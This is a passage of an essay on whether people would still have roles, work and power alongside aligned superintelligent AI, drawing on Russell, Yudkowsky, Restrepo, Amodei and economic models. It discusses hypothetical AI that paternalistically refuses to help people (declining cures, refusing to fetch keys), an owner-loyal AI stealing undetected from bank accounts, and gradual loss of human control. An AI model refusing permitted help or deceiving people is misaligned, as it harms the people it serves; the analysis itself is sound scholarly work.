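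Recent writing on the subject makes stronger claims with less evidence. Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, has a kind of charisma that makes people worry too much about superintelligence. They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a film having good actors. They think people have a limited capacity for worry, so fear of Skynet leaves less for climate change. They didn't measure how much films have contributed, and they call their view on this a conjecture.

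An experiment from the same year gives some reason to doubt that people have a limited pool of worry. Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms that AI is already causing. Worry about climate change might work differently, though, and the experiment tested headlines rather than films.

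### Most stories about AI are bleak

One objection to blaming fiction for optimism about AI is that the best-known films about it are far from hopeful. If stories shaped expectations, one might expect these films to have frightened the public, and to some extent the public is frightened. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

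This is a good objection to the claim that fiction makes people optimistic about AI in general. But someone who is pessimistic about AI can still be sure that people would have an important place if it went well. *The Terminator* may lower her estimate of the chance that AI will be aligned, but she can learn little from it about life with aligned AI, because the film doesn't depict any.

Even bleak films may support the expectation that a good AI future keeps a human role. In *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, humans fight to stop machines from ruling or destroying them, so a happy ending means that people control their own lives again. A viewer who has only seen machines take control by force may come to equate a good outcome with human control.

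The narrower claim is that hopeful stories about AI are few and alike, so they strongly influence what people think success would look like. Grba (2025) makes a similar point in *Insidious Imaginaries*, where he writes that science fiction can limit thinking by "canonizing" certain concepts in place of alternatives. He is mainly concerned with scientists and engineers, and he offers this as criticism and does not test it with an experiment.

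If hopeful AI stories are rare, that could also count against the claim, because many people have hardly met any, and a book can't shape the expectations of somebody who hasn't read it or heard about it. The belief in a human role also has a simpler explanation. People have always lived in a world where humans did the work and made the decisions, so it would be natural for them to assume that this will continue, even if they had never read a novel.

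### An experiment that could settle some of this

No published study seems to have tested the narrower claim, though it wouldn't be especially hard to do. A researcher could recruit 2,000 adults and randomly give each of them one of four kinds of story:

- **Needed:** AI is far cleverer than people and kind to them, and the human characters do work that others depend on.
- **Not needed:** the same society with equally kind AI, where the human characters have good lives but nobody depends on their work.
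- **Hostile:** AI is far cleverer than people and turns against them.
- **Unrelated:** a story without any machines.

She would want several stories of each kind, by different writers, so that one unusually moving character didn't decide the result. The stories should also be about equally enjoyable. This could be difficult, because writers tend to avoid the second kind.

Two weeks later, in what looked like a separate survey, she would ask everyone: "Suppose AI can do practically every mental task better than the best people, and it does what is good for people. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that most adults will have work whose results would be worse if a machine did it instead?" She would ask separately about having a say over the future, understanding the world, mattering to friends and family, and work that people keep only because they enjoy it. She would also ask how likely AI is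 to be kind and how much each person would like to live in such a world, to avoid mistaking general cheerfulness for a belief about human roles.

The most important comparison is between the first two groups, whose stories are equally hopeful about AI. If answers to the conditional question have a standard deviation of 28 points, which is a guess, the average effect Braddock and Dillard found would be about 10 points. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points, so a 10-point effect should be easy to detect. If the two groups gave nearly the same answer, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the human role in a single story shapes what readers expect from aligned AI.

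The hostile stories would test the reply to the objection about bleak fiction. If they lowered people's estimates of how likely AI is to be kind but didn't change their answers to the conditional question, the reply's assumption that the two beliefs are separate would hold. If they lowered both, bleak stories would be weakening the expectation of a human role, and the objection would be much stronger.

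A positive result would show that a story can change this belief, but not that people got it from stories in the first place. To test that, the researcher could ask a new group to describe an ordinary day in a world where AI has gone well, before anyone mentions fiction. Assistants who knew nothing about the writers' reading habits would mark whether anyone in each description does something that others need. The researcher would then ask the writers what they had read and watched. If those who knew hardly any hopeful AI stories included such a person as often as devoted readers of Banks did, the expectation probably comes from ordinary life.

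## Would AI that served human values leave people something to do?

Someone who had never read Banks or seen *Her* could still have a reason to expect a place in a world of kind machines. Most people want more than to have good things happen to them. They also want to do some things themselves, make their own decisions and be useful to somebody. If aligned AI serves what people want, it should take these wants into account, and it can't do that by taking over everything. The argument goes like this:

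1. People want to act, to decide and to be needed, as well as to be safe and comfortable.
2. Too much help can spoil these things.
3. Aligned AI serves what people want.
4. So aligned AI will hold back where its help would spoil them.

This argument is stronger than Banks's suggestion that curious machines would keep people around for variety, because even machines that found no one interesting would only have to be aligned, which is the case under discussion. The fullest versions come from Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

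### When help makes effort pointless

Yudkowsky opens *Free to Optimize* (2009) with courts. He used to wonder why judges follow old rulings when later judges know more. He then learned that the usual reason is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. On this view, a judge's role is to provide stable conditions in which people can pursue their own goals, rather than to produce the best result for everybody.

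A much more capable AI could take away a person's role in shaping her own life in two ways. It could help so thoroughly that her choices no longer affect what happens to her. Or she could rely on it so completely that she stops trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Human parents can't do much of the first because they can't predict their children in enough detail, but a superintelligence might be able to.

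In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants someone to make at least $1,000,000 and predicts that she will make $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. If it had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. A second AI gives her a million no matter how much she is going to earn.

| What she earns | Total with the first AI | Total with the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
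| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the first AI, her total stays the same unless she earns more than a million dollars, whereas with the second, every dollar she earns adds to it. The second AI gave her four thousand times as much as the first and interfered less with her life.

One could object that the first AI hands over $250 and leaves, so if she then did no work she would have only $250. The reply is that the AI predicted her decision before she made it, and would have given her more if she had been going to slack off. A harder case is an AI that gives her a flat million only because it has worked out that this will bring her to exactly $1,999,750. It does the same thing as the generous AI, but now she is back to having no effect on her total. Her complaint then depends on how the AI reached its decision. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks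 "the desire not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent" is a real part of human morality. (To optimize, in his sense, is to steer the future towards what one prefers.)

His tentative solution is a world with better rules and no "meddling gods". People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build airplanes accordingly, rather than praying for it to ignore them. An AI could improve the rules people live under and then stop intervening. One reader objected that the rules people want might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence. A rule against cutting people open, for instance, would need an exception for surgeons. If a mind has to apply the rules, people would again be living under a god, although perhaps a more consistent one.

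### What people would want if they knew more

People sometimes ask for things they don't really want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those improved wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to prevent one. It would give the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's.

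He also guessed that people would want the AI to set a few background rules that anyone could learn, and not to manage the details of their lives. He would like to change one existing rule, that people age and die. But he deliberately left these guesses out of the AI's starting instructions because he might be wrong. His proposal therefore protects a human role only if people would still want one after thinking about it for much longer than anybody has. They might decide that the wish to be needed was a habit left over from a time when human work was necessary.

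The proposal could also, oddly, give people a say over the future without giving them anything to do. An AI that models everyone's wishes could give a man great influence over the galaxy while he sits on the couch. Yudkowsky makes an exception for questions whose answers depend on decisions humanity hasn't made yet. On those, he says, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

### Russell on machines that step back

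Russell wants to build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from people's behavior. Over the years he has given several different answers to whether people could live happily beside such machines.

In an earlier podcast interview, *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines* on The World as You'll Know It, he imagined an AI that could cure every disease and design interstellar ships but declines to, telling people that it would be bad for them in the long run if AI did everything, and that it's time to tie their own shoelaces. He immediately doubted this picture, which makes the AI a parent and humanity a child. He called that "not a good model", and he didn't like the comparison with animals in a zoo any better.

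Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, was less doubtful about the machines than about the people who make them. The machines might "volunteer to stand back" to keep people vigorous, but exertion is tiring, so people might build machines that are a little more helpful than the machines themselves would think wise. He called this slope "very slippery indeed". At a meeting in Dubai, reported by Zawya, he asked why anyone was heading for such a future if they couldn't describe a good version of it.

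He was more definite in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*. He said that if people can't flourish alongside superintelligent machines, even perfectly designed ones, the machines "will actually disappear", because that would be best for us. They might stay available for real emergencies, such as an asteroid on course for Earth. He didn't say that people can't flourish alongside them, and he hoped for "some happy medium" in which the machines stay and civilization is much better than it is now.

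In the same interview, Russell recommended the Culture novels but thought they didn't solve the problem, because in that world "there's still nothing to do". He said only the people who expand the civilization's boundaries have a purpose, that they make up 0.001% of the population, and that everyone else is desperate to join them. Banks gives no such figure, and most of his citizens seem content to stay at home, but Russell is right that very few of them do anything the Culture needs.

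He also told the interviewer, Steven Bartlett, that he had asked hundreds of AI researchers, economists, science-fiction writers and futurists to describe a world where AI does all the work and where they would want their children to live, and that none of them could. He asked some of them at the World Economic Forum. On a Forum podcast, its head of AI, Kay Firth-Butterfield, recalled that he had suggested in 2019 that they lock economists and science-fiction writers in a room together. The pandemic prevented that, but they held workshops anyway.

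This failure is worrying, but it is weak evidence that no such world is possible. Russell points out that utopias are hard to write because nothing goes wrong in them. He also jokes that hunter-gatherers would have dismissed a prediction of office life as crazy. They would have been wrong about the future, even if they had good reason to dislike the idea. Russell is more hopeful in the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell On Why The Future Of AI Is In Our Hands*, where he says that AI could let people "live wisely and agreeably and well", words that John Maynard Keynes used in 1930 about life after the end of economic necessity.

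### How much do people want a role?

The first premise combines three wants, and the evidence for them differs. The wish to act is easy to see in people who run marathons or, as Russell told Bartlett, learn to cook complicated dishes that they could have delivered. The wish to decide is familiar from three-year-olds who resist being dressed.

Russell thinks hobbies lack something, because they benefit only the person who does them, and people work partly to feel useful to others. He mentioned the volunteers in English hospices, who keep dying patients company without pay and find it very rewarding. If his children asked him for career advice, he would suggest work like this, based on understanding other people. But volunteers are self-selected, so they can't show how common the wish to be useful is. Gavin Leech could still be right that few people would give up the Culture's comforts to be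 needed.

Surveys help only a little. Russell told Bartlett that "80%, maybe" of people don't want superintelligent machines to exist. Even if that is accurate, their reason may be fear of being killed rather than a wish to have a job. A June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans is more useful because it covered particular tasks. About three-quarters said AI should have no part in advising people about their faith in God, while about two-thirds said it should have at least some part in developing new medicines. This suggests that people would reserve some activities for humans but not others. However, they were answering about AI as they knew it, and some may have objected to AI giving religious advice because they expected the advice to be bad.

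A better survey would ask people to imagine a machine that could do a task safely, for free and better than any person. It would then ask whether they would still want a person to do it and, if so, how much worse a result they would accept. Many people would probably choose a human doctor at first but change their minds when asked how much worse their treatment could be.

### Everest and the operating room

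Russell told Bartlett that if he wanted to climb Everest, he would hate for somebody to put him on top by helicopter. Helicopters have existed for decades without ruining mountaineering, because climbers want to have climbed the mountain themselves. The same is true of amateur sports, where a woman who runs five kilometers in half an hour doesn't mind that a bus would be quicker. Mountaineering and amateur sports are reserved roles that people plainly enjoy.

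When people reserve an activity for humans, they can still need each other for it. A Sunday soccer team with ten players needs an eleventh, and if she oversleeps, she lets the others down. A robot could play better, but the rules exclude it. An aligned AI could leave people a great deal of life like this by not taking part.

Medicine is different because the benefit goes to somebody else. A surgeon may want very much to be needed, but her patient wants to live, so an AI that serves them both will operate if it would save him and she might not. Yudkowsky similarly writes in *Free to Optimize* that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. He objects to too much help only where the process matters as well as the result.

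Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent just a tenth of those deaths but stood back so that human doctors felt useful, about six million people a year would die who could have been saved. Russell's machine, which waits for an asteroid before it acts, would have to let all of them die, and it is hard to call that serving what people want.

The two cases differ mostly in who bears the consequences. The runner lives with her own slowness, as do teammates who agreed to play with her, but the patient hasn't agreed to anything. Driving falls in between. A man who loves driving could keep doing it on a closed track after machines become much safer drivers, but the pedestrians in his town would have good reason to want him off the road.

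By this standard, a lot of today's work looks more like medicine than like sports. Customers want a roof that doesn't leak, and few care who fixed it. Care and friendship are a partial exception, because a dying woman may want a human beside her and not just good conversation. If so, a hospice volunteer has a role that a machine can't fill, and she has it because of the patient's preferences rather than because the AI held back.

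Premise 4 therefore supports less than it seems to. A machine that could do a job better than a person can't make that person needed by declining to do it. If it refuses to perform surgery, the surgeon's patients do depend on her, but only because the machine has decided to leave the job to her, and it could reverse that decision on a bad day in the emergency room.

The shoelace analogy fails for the same reason. A father lets his son struggle with the laces because the boy will one day have to manage without him. If the superintelligence will always be there, people who practice surgery by hand are preparing for a role in which they will never be needed, and they will know it. The analogy works if the machines do leave, or if people can eventually become as capable as the machines.

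Some people will be happy with only the roles reserved for humans. But people's enjoyment of sports now doesn't show this, because most amateur athletes also have jobs and families that depend on them. A life made up entirely of sports might feel different.

### Telling the machine what you want

Russell's own design leaves people one job that seems necessary, which is overseeing the machine. The machine doesn't know what people want, so it has a reason to ask them before it acts and to let them switch it off. In *If We Succeed*, he describes mathematical results showing that, under suitable assumptions, a machine uncertain about a person's preferences never does worse by letting her switch it off.

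An example with invented numbers shows why. A machine is considering a plan that is worth +10 to a woman if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that she will. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it asks first, and she rejects the plan when she doesn't like it, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Her answer is worth 4, and no machine can give it for her. But suppose the machine has watched her for years and is 99% sure she will like the plan. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 and asking first is worth 9.9, so her answer adds only 0.1. If asking takes any trouble, it may not be worth doing.

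She is needed in both cases, but her role shrinks as the machine learns more about her. Russell expects the machine to always remain a little uncertain, so the role may never vanish completely. It isn't very active, though, because the machine also learns from what people do and don't do when nobody has asked them anything. She could fill the role by living her life, without noticing that she had it.

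This still gives people more of a role than Musk's idea that they might give AI meaning, because it explains what would go wrong without them. It fits best where a person's choice matters in itself. A machine might predict whom someone would marry, but a wedding arranged on that prediction would lack something most people want from a wedding.

### Whose wants, and at what age?

People can want conflicting things, which the argument so far has left out. Suppose a town's older doctors and many of its patients would like medicine to stay human, while their neighbors want AI to take it over. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. He also wanted the AI to listen more carefully to "no" than to "yes", but here both groups are saying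 no, one to AI taking over their medicine and the other to letting their daughters die.

Splitting up wouldn't fully satisfy everyone either. If the doctors start a town without machines, everybody there will know that a perfect hospital is an hour away. The doctors may find it hard to feel needed when their sickest patients keep leaving, and even harder when the patients who stay are dying of something curable.

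People's wants also change, and a machine that serves those wants may change them. Russell asks whether it should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. He worries that it could gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Social media may be an early example. Russell told the World Economic Forum's podcast that its algorithms seem to do better by making people more predictable than by learning what they like, though he said the evidence isn't conclusive because the companies keep the data to themselves.

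A helpful assistant could leave people with less to do without anyone planning it. Bartlett imagined a wise machine refusing to fetch his car keys from upstairs because his muscles would waste away. Russell agreed that this was important, but called it something like "version 2.0", to follow once machines have learned to find out what people want at all. Most people would be annoyed by the refusal and prefer an assistant that fetched the keys. After ten years with that assistant, a man may truthfully report that he has no wish to climb stairs. An AI that serves his present wants will then have no reason to make him climb them, and it would have to overrule him to serve the wants he had at thirty.

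Premise 3 says that aligned AI serves what people want, but a particular AI may serve only its owner. Russell told The World as You'll Know It that a machine loyal only to its buyer would be indifferent to everyone else, and might steal from their bank accounts if nobody could detect it. In *If We Succeed* he also warns that companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology. An AI that serves only its owner might avoid spoiling his favorite hobby while replacing his employees. Yudkowsky's rule that programmers get no extra influence is meant to prevent this, but it is a proposal for how to build AI, and competition may push builders to do otherwise.

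### Someone who had never met the stories

This argument leads to machines that hold back or leave, which also appear in fiction. The people who make it know the fiction well. Yudkowsky published *Free to Optimize* on 2 January 2009, the same day as *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* and four days after "Amputation of Destiny", his complaint about the Culture. His 2004 proposal mentions *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots protect people so well that they lose their freedom. Russell cites Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people grow feeble in the care of a machine, and discusses *Wall-E*, whose humans live on a cruise ship in space and have grown too fat to do anything.

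Reading novels doesn't make the authors' argument wrong, and they mostly use these novels as warnings. But if the premises seem plausible only to people who know the stories, the argument gives no support independent of the stories. One way to check is to imagine putting each premise to someone who has never come across a story about intelligent machines, such as a sensible farmer in 1850.

She would accept that people want to act, decide and be useful, because she has seen old men go on mending fences after their sons have told them to rest. She would also accept that too much help can spoil people. Alexis de Tocqueville reached a similar conclusion about whole nations, without considering robots, when he warned in 1840 of a mild and caring government that would keep its citizens in permanent childhood.

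Premise 3 would puzzle her until somebody explained what "aligned" means, and then she would see that it is true by definition. She might ask whether anyone could build such a thing, but that is a different question. The idea that machines could do all the work isn't new either. Russell pointed out on the World Economic Forum's podcast that Aristotle discussed looms that weave and instruments that play by themselves, and concluded that they would remove the need for workers. This is weaker evidence that the idea is independent of fiction than it looks, because Aristotle introduced it by mentioning the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus, which he got from Homer.

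She would agree that a wise helper should let children play their own games and let a man build his own barn, but she would find it monstrous to apply this conclusion to a child with diphtheria. She would arrive at the reserved roles without relying on fiction, and would refuse to extend them to medicine for the same reasons as Yudkowsky.

She would be least likely to accept that the machines should leave altogether. If a helper is clever enough to know which kinds of help do harm, it can stop giving those and keep curing diphtheria. Leaving makes sense only if its mere presence ruins everything, which Russell raises as a possibility but doesn't argue for. Nine years before *Her*, Yudkowsky's proposal included a machine that shuts itself down if people wouldn't want it, so the idea isn't simply borrowed from the film. But departure is convenient for a storyteller, and it is the part of the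 argument that most needs support from outside fiction.

The test is a thought experiment, so the imaginary farmer's answers tend to reflect the views of whoever invented her. Interviewers could try a version of it with real people who know few stories about machines, asking about a very capable and devoted human servant before mentioning AI. If people want the servant to let them do their own cooking but still to save their lives, they have accepted most of the argument. The interviewer could then ask whether they would ever want the servant to leave for good.

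## Would people still be needed for work or keep power?

If machines held back out of respect for people's wishes, people would mostly have roles reserved for them. The theory of trade gives economists another reason to expect work for people, which doesn't depend on the machines' restraint and holds even if machines are better than people at everything.

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than others would, counting whatever else she could have done with the time. A common textbook example is a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire. He still pays a secretary who is worse than he is at both typing and making deals, because an hour he spent typing would be an hour he couldn't spend making deals.

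### Reports, drawings and wages

In this invented example, a machine and a person can each write reports or make drawings.

| | Reports per hour | Drawings per hour | Cost of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 drawings |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 drawing |

The machine is far better at both writing reports and drawing, but the person should write reports. Each report she takes over frees the machine to make two more drawings, while she makes only one fewer.

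So there is always something useful for her to do, but the most she can earn depends on the price of computing. Nobody will pay her more for a report than a machine would cost. If a machine-hour rents for $2, a report costs $0.002, so she can earn at most $0.002 an hour, or $4 in a working year of 2,000 hours. If computing is so scarce that a machine-hour rents for $20,000, she can earn up to $20 an hour with the same skill, or $40,000 a year.

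Four dollars a year may be less terrible than it sounds if machines have made everything else cheap too. At $2 a machine-hour, a drawing costs $0.001, so an hour of her work still buys up to two drawings, which is more than she could make for herself. If food and housing had become as cheap as drawings, she would be fine. But machines can't make more land in the middle of a city, and growing food takes land and energy that data centers may also need. If her rent stays at $1,000 a month, she can't afford a place to live even though she has a job.

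*On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no law of economics ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay above any particular level.

### Why machine time might stay expensive

The price of machine time limits what a person can earn for work a machine could also do. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks that price could stay high, because computing power is limited at any moment and people don't need it to work. In his example, a unit of computing could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same unit could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so it is better used there. The human therefore sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

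This works only while there is enough engineering to keep the machines busy. Replacing the human doctor with the AI adds $800 to the value of the appointment. If the best other use of the computing is worth less than $800, and the doctor has nothing else to do, the AI should take over. Smith replied to readers who expected computing to become extremely cheap that a richer society will always find more valuable things to do with it. He may be right, but the theory of comparative advantage guarantees only that machine time will have some price, which could be $2.

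Smith accepts that good jobs aren't guaranteed. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them because the land and human effort used to keep them were worth more elsewhere. People and AI compete for energy in a similar way. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into computing, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks this is unlikely, partly because chips are hard to make for reasons besides energy, and partly because governments would probably step in.

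When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that plentiful jobs were possible but not certain, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. He also suggested laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. In this version of the argument, people's wages may depend on whether they still have the power to pass such laws.

### Amodei on work and meaning

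Amodei has also argued from comparative advantage, but only for the short term. In 2024 he wrote that it would "continue to keep humans relevant", in a line quoted by societas.online. He thought AI would eventually become too cheap and capable for this to hold.

In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Amodei explained how this argument might fail. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with them could make trading with them not worthwhile. In the example above, the machine writes a report in 3.6 seconds. If it needed four seconds to tell the woman what to write and check her work, it would be quicker writing the report itself, and she would have no job at any wage.

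Amodei also doubts that AI will leave gaps for people to fill, as earlier machines did. When machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%, and their wages may rise. But AI companies look for each model's weaknesses and correct them in the next one. He expects AI to be good at the new jobs that people would otherwise move into, too. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but Amodei describes his remedies for job losses as ways to gain time.

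Amodei is more hopeful about meaning. In a 2024 passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he says it is probably a mistake to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and this doesn't seem to bother them much. In 2026 he added that society will have to break the link between economic value and self-worth, and might not handle this well.

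The comparison with people who aren't the best in the world is weaker than it looks. An average plumber doesn't mind that there are better plumbers, but she is still needed because they are busy. Her work depends on comparative advantage, which Amodei expects to fade. He acknowledges that people can still contribute in this way today, and adds that they also enjoy many things with no economic value. His argument therefore supports reserved roles, but it doesn't settle whether a life made up of them would be good enough.

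### Restrepo's long run

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if two assumptions held. The first is that AI becomes able to do every kind of work, given enough computing. The second is that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic in May 2025, so he and Amodei aren't entirely independent witnesses.)

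He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is everything else, and might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. The number of people grows much more slowly than the number of machines, so any bottleneck that relied only on people would eventually limit growth. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of the work in every bottleneck. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because it isn't worth the computing power.

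If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the value of a unit of computing. Before AGI, more machines could make each worker more valuable. In this formula, human work simply adds to the total, and a worker earns the value of the computing she saves. This is the same ceiling that limits the pay of the woman who writes reports. Labor's share of national income is then

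H / (Q + H)

which falls towards zero as Q grows. If some work is supplementary, the share is even lower.

Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain does perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so eight billion brains would do about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, and that all of today's computers do about 10²¹. Computing would have to grow by a factor of 100,000 to 10 million before labor's maximum share fell to half. By his figures, it grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and about a thousandfold again since then. At that pace, the required growth would take another 30 to 50 years. But labor's share could fall much sooner if AI needs far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

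A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they did before. In a competitive economy, they must therefore be worth at least that much outside the zone. He concludes that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources.

That condition matters because workers in the zone would need land and energy too. If AI companies had bid up the price of both, those workers might not be able to afford to go there. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, since AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and people own those resources anyway. But many people own no land, and a tenant gains nothing when her landlord's property becomes more valuable. Total wages can also rise while some workers lose out. A worker with a skill that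 machines can't yet copy may earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as machines can copy the skill.

Restrepo also disagrees with Smith about the price of computing. Smith expects the value of AI's best uses to rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the price settles at a constant level, so wages level off too. If AI also does scientific research, his equations imply that wages will keep rising as technology improves, but more slowly than output, so labor's share still goes to zero.

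He ends by pointing out that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". People would still be needed in the strict sense that each of them saves some computing, but that is probably not what they mean when they say they want to be needed. The woman who writes reports saves the machine 3.6 seconds for every hour she works.

### Hands, and the human touch

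Restrepo's result depends on machines being able to do both physical and mental work. According to Moravec's paradox, walking and picking things up are often harder for computers than tasks people consider difficult, like playing chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to his equations and finds that physical bottlenecks can keep labor's share of income above zero, even with unlimited computing. Amodei doubts that this would protect jobs for long, because powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. If he's wrong, people would still be needed for work, but much of it might be carrying things for machines that do the mental work.

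Buyers may also want a person to do the work. *What will remain for people to do* lists this as one of three limits on automation, along with comparative advantage and tasks that people think require a human's moral judgment.

Restrepo is skeptical about the human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked one. Amodei's sister had medical problems during a pregnancy and found that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had a better bedside manner than her care providers. Both examples involve patients who want to get better, so they are less relevant to a couple who want their friends to play at their wedding, or a fan who wants to see a singer in person. In those cases the performer is part of what the buyer wants, and no amount of computing can replace them. Restrepo's first assumption and his ceiling on wages both fail for this kind of work.

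How much this matters depends on what people do with their money as they get richer. Suppose they spent a fifth of their income on other people's services, however rich they became. Those workers would then keep earning a fifth of all income. If people instead spent most of each extra dollar on things that machines make, labor's share of income would shrink, even though the work survived. It would also matter who had the money. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, millions of musicians might compete to play for a few hundred customers.

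Moral judgment is different again, because the person being judged often can't choose who judges them. A defendant gets a human judge if the law requires one, so this kind of work lasts as long as people who want human judges have enough power to insist on them.

### How people could lose power without a revolt

Democracies give people a formal say through elections, but people also have influence because governments and companies need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Gradual disempowerment is their name for what happens as it disappears: people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. It could go like this:

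1. **Workers:** Companies replace staff with AI because rivals that do so are cheaper and faster. Young people see this coming and stop training for the jobs that remain. Strikes lose their force.
2. **Customers:** About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. As people earn less, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.
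3. **Taxpayers:** The state collects more of its money from AI companies and less from wages. It then has less to gain from good schools or a healthy population.
4. **Soldiers and police:** An army of citizens may refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of machines under the government's control wouldn't have to be persuaded, and AI surveillance could stop the protest before the crowd formed.
5. **Officials:** AI systems draft laws and apply them. People can still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on advice that nobody can check without more AI.

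No AI has to disobey anyone in this sequence. The manager asks for lower costs and gets them, and the minister gets a balanced budget. They may also have good reasons, since a company that kept all its staff might go bankrupt and a country that refused to automate its army might lose a war.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might not work. The payments would make up for lost wages, but they would make the political problem more dangerous, because people who used to fund the state would now depend on it just when it had less reason to listen to them.

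Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of what happens. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are thriving, with better tools and wider audiences, but have little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure food or freedom, and may eventually die out.

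People might even matter less to each other. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from each other, so some people may come to prefer them. A son might call his mother less often, even though her love for him would be no less real.

### How strong is this argument?

The best historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", whose governments rely less on taxing their citizens and can therefore ignore them more easily. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in the 1960s, and remains one. This suggests that good institutions can survive, at least for some decades, when a government depends less on taxpayers. However, most Norwegian adults still work and Norwegians still make up the army, so Norway has gone through only part of the sequence.

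Retired people are another partial counterexample. They mostly don't work or serve in the army, but politicians in rich democracies try hard to please them. Votes clearly give people some power even when they aren't economically necessary. But retired people also have working children who care about them, and the officials who set pensions expect to draw one themselves. Neither protection would exist in the same form in a society where nobody was needed.

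*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That progress might be interrupted, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes at first and could use them to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate something like this, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The outcome would depend on how quickly people noticed what was happening and how long their votes continued to count.

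AI alignment might weaken this argument, because people could ask AIs that serve them for help in protecting their influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other things, AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests. These delegates might help a lot, but an ordinary citizen's delegate would be up against the much larger systems of companies and governments.

If "aligned" means that each AI does what its owner wants, gradual disempowerment remains possible, since all owners can get what they ask for while people collectively lose control. If it means that a superintelligence serves humanity as a whole, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, that AI would have a reason to stop the process if people didn't want it. The argument is therefore strong against the view that obedient machines are enough to preserve a human say, but much weaker against the view that a single AI will look after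 everybody. Anyone who holds the second view still has to explain why people would build such an AI and what say they would have afterward.

Amodei, whose company builds some of these systems, accepts much of the concern. In his 2026 essay, he writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He also notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the US economy in his day, and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, already exceeds that share of today's economy.

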